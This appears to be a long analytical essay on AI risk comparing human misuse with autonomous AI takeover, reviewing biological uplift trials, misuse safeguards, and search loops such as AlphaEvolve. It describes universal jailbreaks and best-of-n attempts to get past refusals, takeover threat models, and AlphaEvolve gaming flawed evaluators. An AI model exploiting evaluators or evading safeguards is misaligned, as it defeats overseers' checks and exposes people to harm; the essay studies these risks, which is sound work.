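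A more serious difficulty is that the paperclip owner's plans are of ordinary human quality, whereas the search argument concerns plans that no human would have thought of. He and the machine together have all three properties, but only the capability is superhuman. He could fail as other conspirators have, by overlooking something or trusting the wrong person. His chances depend on how much better engineering can make up for ordinary strategy.

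*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that people who controlled an aligned artificial general intelligence (one that tries to do what they want) could use it to subjugate everyone else. This only partly supports the third step, because the paper assumes an AI that pursues goals and surpasses humans at everything, including planning.

They also say that a system that only follows rules of thumb learned in training might seek power, without planning or malice, if doing so had earned reward often enough. But they suggest that such systems may be less prone to extreme power-seeking than planners, and they list building them as one way to reduce the risk of AI takeover without making misuse more likely.

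### Four objections

Sceptics reply that this is the familiar problem of dual-use technology. Nielsen agrees but says that AI makes the problem arrive faster. General AI also differs from earlier weapons because it is useful in many fields at once and very easy to copy. But someone who copies a model still needs a laboratory. After the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in print that a simple bomb was possible, at least two people produced plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built either one, perhaps because fissile material was so hard to get. The danger from AI is greatest where knowledge is the main obstacle, and much smaller where the main obstacle is getting a controlled material.

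A reader could also fairly object that the modified paperclip story only moves agency from the AI to a person. But anyone who objects this way must accept that the danger remains even when the AI does no search. The objection fits Soares's view that a strong plan is frightening whatever produced it.

Another objection is that humanity could recover from misuse but not from an AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, but say that a case for extinction risk must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. An engineered pandemic would not sabotage a vaccination campaign, as a hostile planner might. A dictator would resist efforts to recover, so the objection applies strongly to mass killing by a small group but only weakly to a seizure of power,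 which is also the case that depends most on human planning.

The most hopeful objection is that defenders will have AI too. Nielsen calls an early version of this "the best skeptical response of all", and agrees that societies have usually managed new dangers as they appeared. But he worries that defences will come too slowly, because a discovery can spread in days while defences often require whole societies to change. In 2014, by an estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on protection from fire and lost $55 billion to it. The figures show that starting a fire costs far less than guarding against one, but also that a rich society can live with a danger that anybody can create. Nielsen also notes that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, which is another sign that defence may be affordable. Whether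 defenders win probably depends on how much warning they get, which isn't guaranteed.

### Easier to prevent, easier to see, harder to scale?

Those who separate human-directed danger from autonomous danger point to three differences. All three mostly suggest that the human-directed kind is easier to handle.

Governments already have ways to regulate people who might misuse AI, such as restricting access to models, screening DNA orders and arresting conspirators, whereas nobody has a proven method for making a powerful planning AI safe. These controls are less effective when the person misusing the AI runs the government. They are also less effective against what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it, because punishment does not deter them.

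People who direct AI systems have to communicate, buy equipment and move money, which leaves traces that a plan formed inside a neural network would not. These traces help only if somebody acts on them. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, ran several weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to prospect for uranium, and it still carried out attacks. A lone user who needed only a few answers from an AI system would leave fewer traces.

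Human attention is also a limit, because one person can make strategic decisions for only so many systems, while autonomous planners could run in any number. This limit restrains someone trying to control a country more than someone releasing a pathogen, since a pathogen needs no further instructions. It does not apply when thousands of people each have one system.

People who still prioritize the danger of humans misusing AI usually argue that advanced capability will arrive well before AI that can plan, leaving years in which misuse is the only threat. But the leading systems already plan over many steps.

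### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that some serious risk remains even when AI does not search at runtime. One plausible route to large-scale harm is enough to support it. Such a route requires someone who wants to cause the harm, a system that does not search but helps that person substantially more than other resources would, and remaining barriers that sometimes fail. Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist, and Evo 2 shows that a model without plans can contain relevant knowledge behind a fragile safeguard. The size of the risk depends largely on measured uplift, but the weak claim seems very likely to be true even without a precise measurement.

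The strong claim is that capability is the main danger and search is secondary. This view is not rare. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts views on AI risk by the reasoning behind them, lists eight speakers who see the danger in human misuse rather than autonomous AI. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, tries to quantify a version of the claim. He argues that a malicious person with "savant" software, which beats humans in only one or a few domains, can already do most of what people fear from a superintelligence.

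His numbers come from a model he published earlier in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017). In the model, E people or groups can each end civilisation, each with the same independent probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), so its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. A superintelligence with the same P as a biologist adds only one to E, which shortens the median for the group of 3,000 by 28 days.

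That result depends on giving the superintelligence the same P as a biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, and the machine accounts for roughly 94 per cent of the annual risk. He answers that a world with 50,000 dangerous biologists, who would pose about the same risk as the machine, is nearer and more probable than murderous software. That may be right, but the formula cannot produce that forecast. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody's attempt affects anyone else's, which poorly describes a planner that adapts to its opponents.

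To establish the strong claim, researchers would have to compare equally capable systems with and without search, and show that most of the expected harm remains without it. If the systems were not equally capable, the one without search might look safer only because it was weaker. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without search and the older AlphaGo Fan, which used search, are nearly such a pair. With a similar pair in biology or computer security, researchers could test directly how much danger search itself adds.

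## How much does a question-answering system help someone who wants to cause mass harm?

The answer depends on uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task above what it would be with their other resources alone. Most measurements of uplift for mass harm come from biology, since a pandemic is the clearest way for a few people to kill very many. Uplift is large on written work. The largest public laboratory trial found little uplift, but it used models from mid-2025, and newer models give better advice.

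### How researchers measure uplift

A model can answer dangerous questions correctly without helping the user, who might have found the same answers online. To measure how much the model helps, researchers give two groups the same task and let only one of them use the AI system. The control group usually has the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift.

How much a system appears to help depends heavily on the study's design. Novices have more to gain from help, but experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Written plans are cheap and safe to test, while laboratory work shows whether people can carry out their plans. If the model refuses many of the questions, the study measures the model and its safeguards together, so researchers who want to know the worst case use a version that doesn't refuse.

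Readers also need to check whether a multiple refers to the chance of success or to the odds (successes divided by failures). If 20 per cent of the control group succeed and 54 per cent of the group with AI do, the chance of success is 2.7 times as high with AI, but the odds are 4.7 times as high.

### Written plans in 2024 and 2025

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first comparisons, run by the research organisation RAND. Small teams played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. On a nine-point scale of how workable the plans were, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models had their ordinary safeguards,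 and refusals hindered the teams. Planning such an attack may also be so hard that every team would have done badly, whatever help it had.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Each worked alone on five written tasks, using either the internet or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant, though a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Some critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant (Walsh, 2024). The experts may have gained more because of their expertise, or because only they had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions.

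GPT-4 had no tools in this study and predates reasoning models, so it is probably the closest of all the systems in these studies to one that answers without runtime search. Its measured uplift was small. The later results come mostly from reasoning models, and nobody has separated the effect of reasoning on uplift from the effect of knowing more biology. Those results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much uplift a network without search could provide if it were trained on such models' answers.

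By 2025, results on written plans differed from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People who had the newest model, Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

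Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards and security measures, as a precaution. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model required them, so the decision does not show that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether tests of this kind track the real risk that an amateur will develop a weapon. Anthropic attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to better models. That is probably most of the explanation, but Anthropic's participants also had a model that never refused, which may account for some of the difference.

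The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, which a model answers without a human user. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. A high score shows that good advice is available, which is necessary for uplift, but somebody still has to obtain the advice, understand it and use it.

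### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, alongside the internet. The rest had only the internet. Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. They had no human guidance, and nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose.

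Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably, though it probably didn't triple their chance of success. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far.

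So few participants completed the central tasks that the main comparison is weak. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, though it does little to show that they made no difference.

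### Novices at a computer

Research by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with AI or without it.

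Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts also took four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

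The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar for written laboratory protocols. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also found in its own laboratory studies that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task with enough successes to look for it. AISI gave few details of its laboratory studies, so it's hard to tell whether the tasks, the models or the participants account for the difference.

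### Why written tests and laboratory trials diverge

Experts write most test questions, using technical language and including the facts that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which facts matter, or that a photograph would help. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image. Novices are also worse than experts at noticing that an answer is wrong.

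Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. That fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) points to a less reassuring cause of the trial's low uplift, which is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, for example about which materials to use in one of the central tasks. This analysis of the trial's transcripts, by SecureBio and RAND, also found that models from 2026 gave better answers. Better models would help little if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, but developers routinely fix wrong advice. The trial's result may therefore already be out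 of date. Better answers don't prove that a novice would complete the work, though, and only a new laboratory trial could settle how much has changed.

Other evidence, though thin, suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, and all of them did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational laboratory skills. But the low completion rates in the Active Site trial show that learning one skill is much easier than completing a whole sequence.

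### What the newest models offer to people who know more

These trials usually test novices, but novices may not be the users who matter most. In an invented example, if a novice has a 0.01 per cent chance of success and AI multiplies it by ten, the chance rises by 0.09 percentage points. If a trained biologist has a 2 per cent chance and AI multiplies it by only 1.5, the chance rises by one percentage point. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, so either group could still add more to the total risk.

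Evidence on skilled users now comes mainly from the developers. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with the model scored 0.64 on average on a written task, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. By July, Anthropic was also treating Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known weapons. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category that brings stronger safeguards.

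These classifications are decisions about how cautious to be, not estimates of anyone's chance of building a weapon. They also don't isolate the value of advice, since current models can use tools too. Still, the companies found at most mild uplift in 2024 and now treat serious uplift as their working assumption, and the written trials support that change.

### Models that predict molecules

Some biological and chemical models have no goals and cannot hold a conversation. A user supplies a sequence or a desired property, and the model returns a prediction or a design. One example is Evo 2, the genome model whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data.

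In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company showed that redirecting such a system can take little effort. Their software proposed molecules and scored them as possible medicines, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. As a demonstration, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead, and the software produced about 40,000 toxic candidates in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article about AI and biological weapons, has that figure in its headline. The researchers made none of the molecules, and turning a molecule that a model predicts to be toxic into a usable weapon would take much more work.

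The software searched over molecules and ranked them by a predicted property, but it did not represent attacks, victims or any other possible consequences. People supplied the harmful purpose, so a rule against consequentialist search would not have stopped them.

A 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues concerns a later stage, when companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI protein-design software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, and found that existing screening tools did not reliably detect them. They then helped develop and distribute software patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work, though the patched tools still missed some. The team did this work on computers, so it shows a gap in screening but not that an attacker could have made a working protein.

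Design models mainly help people who already know what to ask for and how to test the result. A chatbot could reduce the expertise needed by explaining how to use these models. Studies that test chatbots and design models separately may therefore miss part of the uplift from using them together.

### Attempts and chances of success

The expected number of disasters equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how uplift affects this total.

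| | 0.1% chance of success | 0.3% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 0.1 expected disasters | 0.3 expected disasters |
| 500 attempts | 0.5 expected disasters | 1.5 expected disasters |

If the attempts are independent, an expected 1.5 disasters means a chance of about 78 per cent that at least one occurs, compared with about 10 per cent in the safest case in the table.

Advice directly affects an attempt's chance of success. It can also indirectly increase the number of attempts, if people who would have given up at the start now think they can succeed. If 100 attempts would lead to 0.1 expected disasters, tripling the chance of success raises that to 0.3. With five times as many attempts as well, it rises to 1.5. Uplift trials measure only the effect on the chance of success. A trial that recruits volunteers and assigns them a task cannot measure the effect on the number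 of attempts, because everyone in it is already trying.

An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a large uplift in one step may matter little. Suppose that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of writing a sound plan, then a 2 per cent chance of carrying out the laboratory work, then a 10 per cent chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 0.1 per cent. Perfect help with the plan would only double it, while help that raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 2 to 6 per cent would triple it. This is why the dispute over written tests and laboratory trials matters. A result like that of Zhang and colleagues could be correct and still change the total risk by less than the modest laboratory effect that Hong and colleagues estimated.

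### The case for doubt

Sceptics think that both factors are small and that advice cannot raise them much. An attacker needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and a chatbot supplies none of these. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to acquire materials, so a real novice would have had a harder time than anyone in that trial. Even people with good instructions can fail for lack of tacit skill. Very few people want to cause mass death, fewer still would persist through months of failed experiments, and some of those would attract attention before they succeeded.

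Anthropic replies that the material barrier is falling because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard kits and equipment are easier to obtain. That is a fair point about the trend, but it doesn't show how high the barrier still is. The strongest reply about skill is that wrong advice caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on inexperience. A real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training.

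The scarcity of attackers is the hardest point to test. Aum Shinrikyo is one case, and its poor results suggest that attackers may find the work hard. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. These may not have been attempts to build a weapon, so they don't establish how many attackers there are. But they do suggest that counting only lone novices would leave out some of the people AI can help most.

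The sceptics seem right that today's chatbots have not put mass killing within reach of ordinary people, but their case is weaker as a forecast. An attacker must get past every barrier they name, so the chances of passing each one multiply. This keeps the overall chance of success low, but it also means that moderate improvements at several steps could combine into a large increase in that chance.

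### Which safeguards work on a system without goals?

Safeguards against misuse can work on a system without goals, because refusals, access tiers, withheld training data and DNA-synthesis screening all limit what people can obtain. If the system is not pursuing anything, it also has no reason to look for a way around these safeguards, so the developer only has to guard against people.

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs called classifiers to block harmful exchanges. Both can fail against a determined user. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested. The effort needed has risen, though. For biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later.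 A novice would presumably need much longer. Refusals help little with a model that only completes genetic sequences, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may make the same request, and the model has no conversation to help distinguish them.

Access tiers limit sensitive capabilities to users the developer has checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI limits the full biological capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted companies. The plan in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also includes trusted access for qualified defenders. Tiers let useful research continue, but they depend on the developer judging people correctly, and a malicious insider may have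 excellent credentials.

Refusals and access tiers soon stop working once anyone can download the model. Leaving dangerous data out of training is more promising for such models, because a model cannot provide information it never learned. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent harmful capabilities without removing benign ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the technique will be. Further training might also undo the protection, as with Evo 2.

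DNA-synthesis screening applies whichever model produced the design, and it works equally well against an attacker who used no AI. But it stops an order only if the company handling it screens orders and the screening software recognises the sequence. The *Science* paper shows that defenders can repair this software when someone finds a gap before an attacker does. Much of the protection is still voluntary, and Gounder notes that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases.

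These measures are worth having even if they don't stop every attempt. UK AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious people being able to use it in practice the "adaptation buffer". Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this period, which gives governments time to improve screening and prepare for outbreaks.

### Advice is different from action

Someone using a question-answering system still has to act on its answers, whereas an agentic system can do much of the work itself. Measurements of agents therefore cannot show how much a question-answering system helps. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the two kinds of help separately, with one set of tests for biological knowledge and another for tasks such as programming a laboratory robot or designing proteins with other AI tools.

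An AI system that acts through tools can remove obstacles that advice alone leaves in place. UK AISI estimates that AI might shorten one specialised biological design task from weeks to days, mainly because of agentic abilities such as finding information across several databases. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to models that have extra scaffolding or can automate laboratory work. Agents could also increase the number of attempts, because one person can run many agents.

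The division between question-answering systems and agents is less firm in practice than in a test report. People in the Active Site trial went back to the models throughout their work, at an average of 23 prompts a day, and so got some of an agent's benefits, though more slowly.

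## What happens when people search through an AI's answers?

When a medical team asks a model for many plans, keeps the best and requests variations, this outer loop can search over outcomes even if the model never compares options. The search is stronger the further selection can move the results from what the model usually writes. How dangerous it is depends largely on what the team leaves out when it scores the plans.

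### How far can choosing the best answer go?

The simplest version, best-of-n sampling, has one round, in which someone draws n answers independently, scores them and keeps the top one. Researchers measure how much this changes the probabilities of different answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each answer's probability after selection by its usual probability, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers that selection produces. The result is in nats, and zero means no change.

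We can calculate the shift by ranking everything the model might write from worst to best and letting u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The shift is the average logarithm of that factor over selected answers, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

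Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model gives just two answers, equally often, selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a shift of 0.69 nats regardless of the number of samples. The formula is nearly exact when samples hardly ever repeat, as with long treatment plans. They also show that the answer chosen from n samples beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94 per cent for 16 samples and 99.9 per cent for 1,000.

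The same mathematics shows that choosing the best of n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely. If a model writes a catastrophic plan once in a billion answers, choosing the best of 1,000 produces that plan at most once in a million. This is reassuring for plans that the model almost never writes, but less so for answers that are only uncommon. Attackers already use best-of-n to get past safeguards. If a model fails to refuse a request once in a thousand tries, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer.

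Repeated rounds of selection can shift a model's answers much further than a single round of the same size. Suppose a team runs ten rounds, picking the best of 16 answers in each and asking the model for variations on it in the next. The limits for the rounds add up, so selection can shift the final answers by up to about 18 nats relative to a model that revises its own answer ten times with no selection. This takes 160 answers, while a single round would need roughly 250 million to allow the same shift.

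### Selection on a flawed measure

A team can't measure a treatment plan's true value before trying it, so it has to rely on specialists' ratings or a simulation, and both contain errors. Suppose that each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the team picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, that plan's score will average about 4.6, because the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The chosen plan's true value is therefore about 2.3 on average, which is much better than an ordinary plan but half of what its score suggests. With a perfect measure,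 the team would have picked a plan worth about 3.2 on average.

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones almost never occur. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are far more common, can remove all the benefit of selection. For example, a simulation might score 499 plans in 500 exactly right but have a bug that gives the remaining plan a random bonus bigger than any real difference in quality. The table shows the average true value of the top-scoring plan under each kind of error, where an ordinary plan is worth 0.

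| Plans compared | Largest possible shift (nats) | True value with normal errors | True value with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 16 plans, the buggy simulation is the better measure, because the bug probably affects none of them. With 1,000 plans, there is an 86 per cent chance that the bug affects at least one. In that case, the plan that gets the biggest bonus from the bug wins, regardless of its quality. As the team compared more plans, it would see the top score keep rising, but the plans it chose would become worthless.

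*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more general account, with an upper bound on how much selection can raise an average score for a given KL divergence. The bound depends on how common extreme scores are in the model's usual output. In the example with normal errors, the bound is 4.9 for 1,000 answers, close to the actual rise of 4.6. The argument requires an exponential average of the scores to be finite. With heavy tails, that average can be infinite, and a small shift in the model's output may then allow a very large rise in error.

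Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the problem in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model in place of true human preferences, trained other models to imitate its judgements, and used the imitators' scores to choose the best of n answers. The true score of the chosen answers fitted the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants. This curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the true score would never fall, so errors in learned measures probably have heavier tails or grow as answers become more unusual.

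### AlphaEvolve, where a program runs the loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how much a loop can add to a model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves computer programs. A user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that turns any candidate into a score. The rest is automatic:

1. Ordinary code picks a promising program from a database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
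2. A language model proposes a change to the program. The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for quantity and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The result goes into the database, and later prompts can build on it.

One program that AlphaEvolve found assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Its core formula is only a few lines long, and it keeps an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources from sitting idle. Another change made an important operation in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A third sped up FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, by 32 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method of the previous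 56 years.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much of this came from the loop. When they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best ones so far, results were significantly worse on both problems they tried. Results on the matrix problem were also worse when the system used only a small language model, so the loop and the model both matter. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the loop works without further training on the problem. A developer who tested only the model's single answers would therefore have underestimated what its users could achieve.

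In the data-centre case, the loop ranked candidates by their effects in a simulation of Google's machines. That is consequentialist search over a very small part of the world, and the model did not have to do any ranking.

The method has since spread and improved. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model for correcting DNA sequencing, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to eight tasks in quantum computing. The loop found circuits for seven of them that needed fewer qubits and fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the best earlier designs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) reports a 290-fold improvement in quantum arithmetic and an 11-fold improvement in a simulation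 relevant to fusion. That system uses teams of agents that share wikis and hold conferences, so it is more than a simple model inside a loop.

Tools for this kind of search are also easy to access. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers an open-source version, which gave competitive results on one set of tasks using a single model that anyone can download.

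#### Loopholes and the need for a score

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, the system would find functions that exploited the gaps between those points. The language model proposed many programs, some happened to exploit a flaw, and selection kept those because they scored well. Nobody had given the model a goal of deceiving the evaluator. This is a real example of the buggy simulation in the table.

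The loop depends heavily on an automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, since it excludes tasks that need experiments by hand. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that many scientific problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate, and the method works best on these. Neither curing a disease nor planning an attack is easy to evaluate. The drug-discovery software that Urbina's team redirected could propose toxic molecules because a program predicted toxicity, but no program can score a whole attack plan as reliably.

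Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject. On one problem, it produced only mediocre solutions until they told it that a better one existed. It then found several better solutions, although they had not told it how to build one.

### The fusion generator

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still omit something important. John Wentworth, whose cancer-curing oracle appeared earlier, gives an example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean power.

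He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would answer yes, but nothing prompts it to mention this. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage. Nobody can take back the plans once they have been shared.

Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. People want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, which are also the problems where they are least likely to know what to ask. He compares AI tools to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. Unlike the obvious dangers of a saw, those of a fusion design may not be apparent.

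The scenario involves a single request, but requesting many designs and choosing among them could make matters worse if the designs that are cheapest and simplest to build are also the easiest to convert into weapons. Someone who compared a thousand designs for cost and simplicity would then unknowingly favor those that are easier to weaponize.

Some commenters doubted the details. One argued that a text predictor could write only what a person might write, so it would be about as careful as people are, but he added that the people it imitated might be unusually careless. If 99 per cent of people who invented a fusion generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, the careless 1 per cent would write all the articles explaining how to build one, and the model would imitate those. Another commenter pointed out that building one would take rare materials and a great deal of electricity, which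 governments watch for. This makes fusion a poor forecast, though it matters less for Wentworth's argument, which needs only some useful design with a hidden and dangerous second use.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that a knife isn't safe in a baby's hands. The usual claim for tool AI is that it would not optimise *against* people, because it would not optimise at all. That would remove one class of risks even if accidents remained. Shah wanted Wentworth to give a reason to think that the remaining risk was large.

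Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. The fix was to put a small rubber wheel on one lever. He took this to show that the design was at fault, not the pilots. Designers who deal with a danger take the risk of getting it wrong once, at the start, but leaving it to users repeats the risk at every use, and eventually one will go badly.

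Shah thought this too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and better tools could help people keep improving with AI. If the rate of dice rolls falls fast enough, the total number stays limited. In an invented example, a constant 1 per cent chance of disaster per year makes disaster almost certain in the long run, but if that yearly chance halves at the end of each decade, the probability that disaster ever happens is only about 18 per cent.

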